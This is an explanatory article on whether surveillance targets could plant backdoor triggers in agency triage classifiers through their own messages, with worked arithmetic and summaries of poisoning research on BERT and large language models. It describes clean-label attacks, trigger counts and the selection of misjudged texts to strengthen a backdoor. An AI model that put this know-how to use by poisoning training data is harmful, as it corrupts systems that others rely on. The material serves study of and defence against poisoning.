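# Backdoor triggers a surveillance target could plant in its own text communications

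## What is a text backdoor, and how could intercepted messages carry one?

Intelligence agencies intercept far more text than their staff can read. One response is a triage classifier, a model that sorts messages into classes such as "routine" and "of interest" so that analysts read only some of them. The model learns from examples. If those examples come from intercepted traffic, the people under surveillance wrote them, and a person who knows or guesses this could try to influence what the model learns. Researchers call the deliberate manipulation of a model's training data *data poisoning*.

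Poisoning can produce a backdoor, a learned link between a feature of a text and a label that leaves the model's behaviour on other texts unchanged. The feature is called the trigger, and it may be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style of writing. The label it produces is called the target label, here usually "routine". (This "target" is unrelated to the surveillance target, the person whose messages the agency intercepts.) *WeDef* (2022), a paper on defences, credits Gu and colleagues with the first discussion of backdoors, in image classifiers, and Dai and colleagues with bringing them to text, both in 2019. The measurements since then come from laboratory experiments on public datasets, and nobody has publicly documented a backdoor that a surveillance target planted in an agency's model.

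### How a classifier learns, and how researchers measure a backdoor

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, takes in a text and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers give a training program thousands of correctly labeled texts instead of writing rules for spotting spam. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's labels match the supplied ones as closely as possible. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates this training stage from the deployment stage, in which the finished model labels new, unlabeled texts.

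Many text classifiers start from a language model that has learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of writing. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller, labelled dataset for a particular task. Retraining means training again with newer data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning the current version. An agency has good reason to retrain because slang and subjects change, which gradually makes an older model less accurate on new messages.

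A poisoned message is a training message that carries the trigger, and the poisoning rate is the share of training data made up of poisoned messages. Clean accuracy is the share of test texts without the trigger that the model labels correctly. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) defines the attack success rate as the share of test texts that the model gives the target label after testers add the trigger, counting only texts whose true label is different.

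Suppose testers set aside 1,000 messages, 900 routine and 100 of interest. The classifier labels 950 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95 per cent. The testers then add the trigger to the 100 messages of interest, and the classifier labels 92 of them "routine", so the attack success rate is 92 per cent.

Both figures need careful interpretation in triage. If 20 of the 50 mistakes in the clean test were messages of interest that the model called routine, the effect of the trigger is the rise from 20 to 92, not the whole 92. Clean accuracy can mislead when most messages are routine, since a useless model that called every message routine would still score 90 per cent here.

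*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) tested whole sentences as triggers in an older type of neural network. With 100 poisoned texts, a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the best attack success rate was around 95 per cent. At rates above 2 per cent, every version of the attack succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean text stayed close to the unpoisoned model's 84.5 per cent, so a developer who checked only that figure would have found nothing wrong.

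In the most common set-up, according to *WeDef*, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned texts to the target label, which makes it a dirty-label attack. A surveillance target who only writes messages cannot change labels, and would have to rely on a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned text keeps its correct label.

### The retraining loop

Agencies do not publish their pipelines, so what follows is a generic version. Real systems may skip steps or reorder them.

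The surveillance target's words enter the training data when the agency intercepts calls, texts and emails and stores some of them. The target chooses the wording and how often to repeat it, but does not know which channels the agency captures or what it throws away.

Software or staff transcribe speech and may translate the text into the analysts' language. The target takes no part in either step. If the classifier trains on translations, its training data doesn't include the original wording, so a trigger would have to survive translation in some recognisable form.

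An analyst or another model labels each message as routine or of interest. The target can make "routine" the likely label by writing something harmless, but cannot assign the label and never sees it. NIST calls this restriction a "label limit" and gives a civilian parallel in which attackers can submit files to a platform that collects malware samples, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. If a model does the labelling, its mistakes can enter the next training set without anyone reading the messages.

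Engineers decide which labelled messages to train on, what kind of model to use and when to replace the old one. The target cannot see these decisions or know the poisoning rate, which depends on how many messages by other people are in the training set.

During triage, the new version of the model labels incoming messages, and analysts read the ones it flags. Their judgements can then serve as labels for the next round of training. The target's text enters the system again here, as messages to be sorted.

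NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data the model later receives. An outsider would normally have to gain control of each separately, but a surveillance target has a little control over both just by continuing to write.

Many attacks on deployed models depend on sending queries and studying the answers, but a surveillance target never sees the triage classifier's output. If a message draws no reaction, the classifier may have labelled it routine, an analyst may have read it and chosen to wait, or the agency may never have collected it. The agency can also miss the classifier's errors. When analysts read only flagged messages, they don't see a message of interest that the model wrongly labelled routine, and no human correction reaches the next training set unless somebody also checks a sample of the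 discarded traffic.

Industrial plants have a similar arrangement. Their operators use detectors that look for signs of cyberattack in sensor readings, and they often retrain these detectors on data from normal operation because the readings drift over time. NIST cites work in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed. As with intercepted messages, the training data comes from the system being monitored. But sensor readings are numbers that an attacker can adjust finely, while a message has to remain readable to its recipient.

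### What separates a backdoor from its neighbours

Correspondents can hide the meaning of a message by agreeing on a code. If "the wedding" means a delivery, a third party who reads the message will take it for family news. A code like this works on human readers and classifiers alike. It works the first time it is used, needs no training data, and leaves the model unchanged. A backdoor is a link stored in the model's parameters that causes a message containing the trigger to get a label that keeps it off the analyst's screen. This can happen even if any analyst could understand the message and the trigger means nothing to either correspondent. One phrase could in principle serve as both code and trigger, but the remedies are different. An analyst who works out the code can recover the meaning of old messages, but this doesn't remove the backdoor from the model.

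In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model's training alone and alters a message, or whatever else the finished model examines, until the model gets it wrong. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that somebody had altered to fool it, mostly with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Evasion like this exploits a weakness the model already has, and retraining on correctly labelled examples may remove it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses retraining to introduce the weakness.

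Other poisoning attacks, which security researchers call availability attacks, aim to make a model worse at everything. In an early example that NIST recounts, Nelson and colleagues (2008) wrote spam full of words that occur in legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it began to block real correspondence. This damage usually shows up in routine performance figures, and an agency that sees its classifier failing will stop relying on it. A working backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged, which makes it more useful for attacking a triage system.

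### Which designs are exposed

A system that is never updated on intercepted traffic cannot learn a trigger from it, so the people under surveillance cannot plant a backdoor by writing messages. This applies to fixed keyword lists and to classifiers trained only once, on public or purchased text. Correspondents can still avoid the keywords, and a supplier could deliver a model that already contains a backdoor.

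A model is exposed to backdoors once intercepts enter its training data, and the exposure grows with each round of training because new messages can get in. Human labelling alone does not prevent this, since a labeller would correctly mark a harmless message containing a trigger as "routine". If a system searches stored messages to answer an analyst's question, planted text can distort the answer as soon as the system retrieves it, without any training or backdoor. That text creates a backdoor risk only if the agency later uses the stored messages for fine-tuning.

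### What is publicly known about models trained on intercepts

The most detailed public account concerns Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. The English versions were +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* and the Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the unit was building a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, from millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation adds that the material included both text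 messages and phone calls, in Lebanese and Palestinian dialects.

The unit used intercepts because existing models handled the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents but not spoken dialects, and transcripts of private conversation hardly exist on the internet. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's lead, told a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024 that the aim was to create the largest dataset possible, with all the Arabic data the state had ever had. The unit also welcomed conversations of no intelligence value. A security source gave +972 Magazine the example of a caller who is waiting by the school and tells someone to come outside, and called such talk "gold" for training. This detail bears most directly on poisoning, because it means the model learned partly from messages that no analyst would have had any reason to keep.

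Sources said the main benefit would be processing large amounts of surveillance material quickly and answering questions about particular people. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it or how the army would use it. They also did not report whether the unit updates it with new traffic. The army declined to answer their specific questions and said only that professionals lead a rigorous process.

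A large language model in its main phase of training learns to continue text, not to label messages "routine" or "of interest", so that training alone would not make this model a triage classifier. For it to have a backdoor in the sense used here, Unit 8200 would also need to have fine-tuned it to sort messages. According to +972 Magazine, the unit already had smaller language models that classify information, transcribe and translate speech, and identify people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Those sound much more like triage classifiers. The article contrasts them with the large model because the large one trains on the store of intercepted conversations, but it does not report what the smaller ones were trained on. The public record therefore does not show that any one system both trains on intercepts and sorts them.

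Later reporting has added more detail about collection than about training. In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing and processing vast quantities of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled certain Israeli military subscriptions and services. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* mentions a system called "noisy message", which scans text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and uses AI to flag those with certain keywords. It is unclear from the article whether the system learns from the texts it scans.

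Intercepts could become development material in France as well as Israel. The Assemblée nationale's *Prévention d'actes de terrorisme et renseignement* (2021) sets out the committee text of a bill on terrorism and intelligence. The bill lets intelligence services keep what they collect beyond the usual time limits, solely for research and development on tools to gather and exploit intelligence. They may not use the retained material to monitor the people concerned. The text provides a legal basis for keeping the data, but it isn't evidence that a French service has trained a model on it.

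### How defence analysts describe the risk

In April 2026, the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv, published *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a long memorandum supported by Israel's cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research arm. The memorandum defines a backdoor much as above and treats it as a way to prepare for a conflict. The trigger may not appear in peacetime, so the model passes routine evaluation. When the trigger does appear in a crisis, the resulting errors look like the ordinary decline of an ageing system.

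Hershkovitz documents no case of a classifier poisoned through intercepted messages. Two of the memorandum's four "real-world" cases are research demonstrations, one on Wikipedia and web-scale image collections and the other on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The other two happened in the field. Users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce racist messages within 16 hours in 2016, and the pro-Russian Pravda network has placed links to its sites in Wikipedia articles, from which they may pass into training data. Neither involved a hidden trigger that switched a classifier's label. The example closest to poisoning through intercepts is a hypothetical one in which synthetic social-media posts train a disinformation detector to treat a foreign campaign's writing style as "ordinary".

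The omission probably reflects the memorandum's focus on outside material that agencies rely on but do not control. Its chart shows six routes for poisoned data, including public datasets, model suppliers, insiders and commercial data brokers, but intercepts are not among them. An agency is likely to regard intercepts as its own holdings, gathered by its own means and kept on closed networks, but the people who write the messages have a motive to tamper with them.

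In the memorandum, Hershkovitz cites experiments in which 250 malicious documents, about 0.00016 per cent of the training text, were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for a year would account for roughly 0.0004 per cent of a 100-billion-word collection, so a small share of the text does not by itself prevent a backdoor. But the researchers in those experiments wrote the documents for this purpose and knew that they would be used in training, and the result concerns a general language model, not the labels of a triage classifier.

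The memorandum's summary calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but its chapter on training pipelines acknowledges that such attacks remain "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". The second statement better fits the documented cases of text backdoors. Hershkovitz also sets a stricter test of success than most laboratory papers do, arguing that an attack with a 95 per cent success rate can still fail in practice if it does not last through model updates or has no effect on anyone's decisions.

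## Why would a classifier attach a label to a recurring phrase?

Training favors features that help a classifier match the labels, whether or not they have any bearing on the subject. If the taxi drivers in one town all end their messages with the same blessing, and all of those messages are routine, the blessing predicts "routine" as well as any word about fares or addresses, so the classifier may well come to depend on it.

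Statisticians call this a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature accompanies a label in the data without being a reason for it. Machine learning researchers also call it a shortcut. A well-known example is in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the standard datasets, words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with the "contradiction" label, and models learned to give that answer whenever one of them appeared.

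*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a backdoor is a spurious correlation created on purpose, a connection Manoj and Blum had noted in passing in 2021. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that this correlation exists only because an attacker distorted the sample, and is absent from the wider population. A surveillance target who keeps repeating a phrase in harmless messages distorts the sample in this way, even though every message is genuine and correctly labeled.

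### A worked example

A naive Bayes classifier, the method behind many early spam filters, is simple enough to work through by hand. It counts how often each feature occurs under each label. From the counts it computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the feature is under one label than under the other. To label a new message, it multiplies these ratios together:

odds of "routine" = (routine messages ÷ messages of interest) × ratio for feature 1 × ratio for feature 2 × …

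The method is "naive" because it treats every feature as independent of the others.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 labelled messages, 9,000 routine and 1,000 of interest. A phrase occurs in 200 of the routine messages and in none of the others. Taken literally, the zero would mean that no message of interest could ever contain the phrase, and the ratio would be infinite. Add-one smoothing prevents this by adding two imaginary messages to each class, one with the phrase and one without:

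(201 ÷ 9,002) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,002) ≈ 22.4

Suppose the starting odds and the other words in a new message together favour "of interest" by 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. If the sender includes the phrase, the odds become 22.4 to 10 in favour of "routine". The probability of "of interest" falls to about 31 per cent, so the classifier files the message as routine. If the starting odds and other words favoured "of interest" by 50 to 1, the message would stay flagged even with the phrase.

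Scores for messages without the phrase hardly change, since its absence multiplies the odds of "routine" by 0.98. This small model therefore has a backdoor, with a poisoning rate of 2 per cent and no false labels in the training data.

The backdoor is also fragile. If 20 of the 1,000 messages of interest contain the phrase too, the ratio falls to about 1.07 and the phrase tells the classifier almost nothing. Other counts give these results:

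| Routine messages with the phrase | Messages of interest with the phrase | Likelihood ratio for "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 20 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1.1 |

A phrase's effect on the classifier depends mostly on how unevenly the phrase is distributed between the labels. A phrase that occurs in only 50 routine messages has a noticeable effect if it never appears in messages of interest, while one that occurs in 2,000 routine messages has no effect if it is about as common in messages of interest.

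A single counterexample halves the ratio. Bringing it back to 22 would require the phrase to occur in 401 of the 9,000 routine messages instead of 200. After 20 counterexamples, the phrase would have to occur in 4,220, far more than one person or a small group is likely to write.

Strangers who happen to use the same words can produce counterexamples, so a rare phrase or sentence structure can make a stronger trigger than a common one. An analyst can also produce one by catching a message that contains the trigger and labeling it correctly, if that message enters the next training set.

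Extra traffic alone does not dilute the trigger. If both classes contain ten times as many messages but still only 200 are poisoned, the ratio stays at about 22, provided that no message of interest contains the phrase. But a larger collection is more likely to include a message of interest that does.

He and colleagues measured the same unevenness in real datasets with a z-score. They subtracted the share expected by chance from the share of texts containing a phrase that had a given label, then divided the result by the standard error. In data they poisoned with false labels at a rate of 20 per cent, the inserted trigger words had z-scores far from those of ordinary words.

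The researchers then deleted the training texts that contained suspicious features and trained the model again. On a set of film-review sentences, the attack success rate for inserted words fell from 100 to 9 per cent, the same rate at which a model trained without poisoned data gave those texts the target label. Removing the correlation had removed the backdoor, which is good evidence that the correlation caused it.

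The signal would be weaker in an agency's data. The phrase in the worked example appears only in routine messages, but its z-score is just 4.7 because nine in ten messages are routine anyway. If the two classes were equal in size, the same 200 messages would give a score of 14.

### How neural classifiers differ from the example

Neural networks do not keep a table of counts, but as in the worked example, the number of poisoned texts matters more than their share. In the 250-document experiments that Hershkovitz cites, Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

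When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on data that included poisoned examples, the number of those examples again mattered more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever their share, and success became common only from about 1,000. There is evidently no universal threshold, and neither experiment involved sorting messages.

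A greater difference is how much each poisoned message contributes. Naive Bayes counts all 200 in full. A neural network changes its parameters in response to its remaining errors, so if the other words already lead it to label a message routine with high confidence, that message does little to link the phrase to the label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* exploited this by placing triggers in texts that another model had labelled wrongly or with low confidence, which worked better than choosing texts at random. A surveillance target's plainly harmless messages would therefore probably have less effect than the arithmetic suggests.

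A neural classifier does not use every correlation in its data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched a large inference dataset for surface patterns that went with a label and kept ten. They edited sentences to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the model's confidence in the associated label dropped. BERT, a language model that developers have often fine-tuned as a classifier since 2019, relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. Neither used a pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, even though it multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten. A defender can therefore use a table of phrases and labels to list suspected triggers, but only a test on the model itself can show which ones work.

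When a network does use a shortcut, it may do so early. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts and traced how a model processed them. Certain attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each word draws on the others, focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Naive Bayes, by contrast, always multiplies in the evidence from all the other words. If a triage classifier behaved like the film-review model, incriminating words elsewhere in a message might count for less than they do in the worked example.

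Counterexamples also help with neural networks, though less predictably. Ravuru and Srivastava also studied classifiers for toxic online comments, which had learned to associate mentions of certain demographic groups with toxicity. They retrained only the final layer, using examples selected so that each cue appeared equally often with both labels. For BERT, accuracy on the combination of group and label with the lowest accuracy rose from 59 to 72 per cent, while average accuracy fell by less than two points. The same retraining did not help on the inference task. They attribute this to patterns in the frozen layers that a new final layer could not reweight.

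### Correlations that nobody planted

Naive Bayes can only count features that its designers list, such as words, but a neural network can also learn the shape of a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tested whether language models tie sentence shapes to topics strongly enough to override meaning. The paper described shape as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In its leading example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, and gives the same answer to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

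A sentence's grammatical shape and its meaning normally vary together, so Shaib and colleagues built a dataset that separated them. They took facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things through a relation such as country, occupation or genre, and gave each relation its own part-of-speech pattern. The sentences said only that the two things were connected, without words like "located" that would reveal the relation, so the pattern was the only clue to it. The training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 relations in four domains: places, people, organisations and creative works. They used it to fine-tune OLMo 2, a family of open language models, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

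The researchers tested five versions of each sentence. The first kept the training wording. The second used synonyms, and the third used antonyms, which reversed the meaning but kept the pattern. The fourth filled the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech, producing nonsense. The fifth was a paraphrase that kept the meaning but changed the pattern. Each version was run with the relation's own pattern and with one borrowed from another domain. The table gives the percentage of facts that the instruction-tuned models completed correctly, first with the relation's own pattern and then with the borrowed one.

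| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

Reversing the meaning with antonyms lowered the models' scores by at most three points, while borrowing a pattern lowered them by 41 to 54 points on sentences worded as in training. If the models had relied on meaning, only the antonyms would have lowered their scores. Memorised facts cannot explain the larger drop, since a model that linked Paris with France would have given the same answer in any pattern.

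Unfamiliar wording could explain part of the drop, especially in the smallest model, which also did badly on paraphrases. It explains much less at 13 billion parameters, where a paraphrase in a new pattern lowered performance by 10 points and a pattern from another domain lowered it by 54. Most of that larger drop therefore came from the pattern's association with the wrong subject.

The Paris example, in which a model answered "France" to gibberish, was not typical, since accuracy on random words was between 13 and 27 per cent. Sentence structure overrode meaning mostly when the sentence still read like language, as an intercepted message normally would.

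Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained, using tasks from a public collection of instructions. One task, classifying the sentiment of tweets, is closer to triage than completing facts is. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was 85 per cent accurate on patterns that counted as familiar and 48 per cent accurate on the rest. GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini 100 and 44. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 per cent on both.

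This evidence is weaker. The researchers could confirm that the collection was in the training data only for OLMo 2, and they call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. That choice alone accounts for some of the gap, because a model that got the original question right is more likely to get a slightly reworded version right. In another experiment, borrowed patterns also led some models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

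In the controlled dataset, each pattern belonged to exactly one relation, a far more complete association than ordinary correspondence would contain. The pattern and the subject occurred together, and the models learned the link during normal fine-tuning, without anyone intending an attack.

Other work has found accidental links of this kind in less artificial data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, a family of open models that share the same fine-tuning examples, and found that they had learned to give shorter replies in Malay and Indonesian. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to rate reviews, using data in which mentions of ambiance correlated with higher ratings. Its accuracy fell when researchers reversed that correlation in the test. They had added tags naming the concept, which made the link easier to learn than in raw text.

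Intercepted messages are likely to contain many such regularities. If shopkeepers write much of the routine traffic, a classifier may come to treat a short order with a quantity and a time as a sign of a routine message, and somebody ordering material for a bomb in the same form would benefit without having planned it. A classifier can also wrongly flag harmless messages. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives dialect markers as an example of the cues that text classifiers exploit. If an agency collects most of its messages of interest from one region, the classifier may flag messages because they use the local dialect, and innocent people who speak it will attract more attention.

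Grunenwald and colleagues tested a training method that identifies relationships that hold across several separate data sources, and it excluded the shortcuts they had built. An agency might apply the method by dividing its traffic by region or network, since a phrase that one group repeats would predict "routine" only in that group's messages. The method needs careful tuning when the misleading feature also carries real meaning, as many phrases in private messages do.

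Accidental triggers also complicate an investigation. If engineers discover that a certain phrase makes the classifier label messages "routine", they have found a fault but have not shown that anyone planted it. They would need other evidence, such as a sudden rise in the phrase's use among a few connected senders.

### Does a larger model learn triggers more readily?

Agencies that once used small classifiers can now fine-tune large language models for the same job. A larger model has learned more about language before it is trained on any intercepts, so it might depend less on a recurring phrase. But it also learns from fewer examples, so it might pick up the phrase sooner.

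Results for older models are mixed. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a 100 per cent attack success rate against BERT and RoBERTa on film-review sentences with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, while an LSTM, an older type of network, resisted the attack. The 2019 experiment with whole-sentence triggers succeeded against an LSTM at the same poisoning rate. The type of trigger and the dataset may matter as much as the age of the model.

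Two studies found that larger models were generally more vulnerable to poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge sentiment, and the model with 3 billion parameters gave more than twice as many wrong answers as the one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. All 24 models generated text instead of assigning labels, and the paper describes its evidence on triggered behaviour as inconclusive.

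In *LoRA Users Beware*, the newer work closest to triage, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models as classifiers. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their clean-label set-up, they inserted words only into texts of one class. In one test, every training text of the chosen class contained a single date. The base model had divided 25,000 test texts fairly evenly, 14,003 to 10,997. After the poisoned training, adding a date to every test text put 24,686 of them in the chosen class.

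Their comparison across model sizes is harder to interpret. They inserted many dates into half the texts of one class, then measured how much accuracy rose when the dates accompanied the correct label at test time. With the smallest LoRA setting, accuracy on film reviews rose by 20 points for a model with 22 million parameters and by about 1 point for one with 8 billion. The smaller rise does not prove that the larger model ignores the dates, because a model that is already accurate has little room to improve. Accuracy still rose by 12 points for a model with 24 billion parameters. In a later thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) concludes that the effect holds across model families and sizes.

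The trigger also appeared far more often in these experiments than a surveillance target could expect to achieve. At the lowest non-zero setting, it appeared in a quarter of the texts of one class, compared with about 2 per cent of the routine messages in the worked example.

Recent tests of other backdoors show no steady trend with model size either. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that backdoors causing misclassification succeeded 100 per cent of the time or close to it in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and worked well at 7, 12 and 70 billion. They succeeded only 2 to 15 per cent of the time in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, yet that model was the easiest to teach to stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also found no clear trend between 1 and 4 billion parameters.

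*Gaperon* (2025) does report that triggers worked more reliably in larger models. Its developers planted harmless triggers that switch the language of the output, and these worked more than 89 per cent of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98 per cent at 8 and 24 billion. *Chunky Post-Training* examined accidental correlations and found that the smallest of three models, at 8 billion parameters, depended on them most, though the 70 and 405 billion versions had learned the same correlations.

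An agency therefore has no good reason to expect that replacing an older classifier with a large language model will protect it. The Llama result also shows why the agency should test its chosen model for the specific error it fears, instead of relying on results for other models of similar size.

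## Can it work when the agency assigns the labels?

A surveillance target writes the messages but the agency labels them, so the target can only attempt a clean-label attack. Such attacks work in the laboratory, but the simplest ones need several times as many poisoned messages as attacks with false labels. The methods that reduce this number rely on information that a surveillance target would not normally have.

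### The clean-label condition

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, define the two kinds of attack formally. A training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is its correct label. The attacker picks a trigger t and a target label ỹ, and wants the trained classifier f to return ỹ for any text that contains the trigger:

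f(x; t) = ỹ

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker inserts a trigger t into a text x whose correct label y differs from the target label ỹ, then adds the pair ((x; t), ỹ) to the training set. In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger only into texts that already belong to the target class (y = ỹ) and keeps their correct label, adding ((x; t), y).

In triage, the dirty-label attack would need a message of interest that contains the trigger and is labelled "routine" in the training set. The clean-label attack needs only a harmless message that contains the trigger. Gupta and Krishna point out that an attacker can place such texts in an unlabelled collection, and the annotator completes the attack by labelling them correctly.

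### What a correct label costs the attacker

A message that the model already labels correctly with high confidence does little to link the trigger to the label. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that learn from their errors, each poisoned message raises the trigger's weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the message's training label.

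If the model already gives a plainly harmless message a 99 per cent chance of being routine, the push is 0.01. If somebody has falsely labelled a message of interest "routine", and the model gives that label only a 5 per cent chance, the push is 0.95, or 95 times as strong.

The gap is smaller in practice because all of a model's predictions are uncertain early in training, so even harmless messages leave some error to correct. Gupta and Krishna report that a clean-label attack usually needs eight to ten times as many poisoned examples as a dirty-label one. They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks, using a rare, meaningless string of letters as the trigger. The table shows how many poisoned examples each attack needed to succeed almost 100 per cent of the time.

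| Task | Accuracy without poisoning | Poisoned examples, false labels | Poisoned examples, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) | 95.4% | under 300 | nearly 3,000 |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 84.3% | under 300 | 1,500 |
| Spam detection (Enron emails) | 99.4% | under 300 | over 10,000 |

With about 300 correctly labelled examples, the success rate stayed below 60 per cent on all three tasks.

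Clean-label poisoning is harder on tasks where the unpoisoned model is more accurate. This fits the explanation above, since a model that already classifies nearly every email correctly has little error left for a trigger to reduce. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways, including text length. If the pattern holds, a good triage classifier would be harder to poison with correctly labelled messages than a mediocre one.

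The amount of other training data matters less. The inference dataset has 392,702 training examples, more than six times as many as the film-review set, yet the attack on it needed half as many poisoned examples. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues can't serve as an estimate here, because their attacker could change training examples in any way and didn't have to keep the labels correct.

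On the Enron emails, the clean-label attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.4 to 52.5 per cent. Gupta and Krishna attribute the drop to the imbalance created by so many extra examples of legitimate mail. Because the model no longer worked on ordinary email, this was not a backdoor in the usual sense, and any developer would have noticed the failure.

An agency might not notice so quickly. If the imbalance led the model to call almost everything legitimate, the equivalent in triage would be the classifier described earlier, which calls every message routine and still looks accurate. The agency would see the failure at once if it measured the share of known messages of interest that the classifier catches.

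*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found a similar result in FLAN-T5-small, a small language model of a newer type, trained to follow instructions. On film-review sentences, a clean-label backdoor worked only when at least 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, which is close to Gupta and Krishna's 3,000 examples among roughly 60,000. With false labels, poisoning only 0.2 per cent produced a success rate of around 40 per cent.

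### Why texts that the model misjudges are more effective

By the same arithmetic, a clean-label attack should be more efficient if it uses harmless messages that the model is likely to misclassify. If the model gives such a message only a 30 per cent chance of being routine, the push on the trigger's weight is 0.7 instead of 0.01. The label is still correct, but the message affects training almost as much as a falsely labelled one would.

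Gupta and Krishna produced such texts by substituting words in examples from the target class until a surrogate model, which the attacker trained to stand in for the victim's, misclassified them. The substitutions were meant to preserve the meaning, so that a person would still assign the original label. This method needed as little as a fifth of the poisoned examples that the ordinary clean-label attack needed, and accuracy on the Enron emails stayed at 99.3 per cent. When the trigger varied from text to text, the attack needed around 1,000 examples, almost three times as many as with a fixed trigger.

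The idea came from research on images. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Turner and colleagues altered pictures of the target class to make them harder to learn before adding the trigger. *KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to text. It describes the model's confidence in the target label as depending on evidence from the original text and evidence from the trigger. If the attacker weakens the first, training has to strengthen the second.

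Their rewriting raised the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 56.2 to 98.8 per cent on film-review sentences, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. A whole-sentence trigger already succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time without rewriting, so it had little room to improve.

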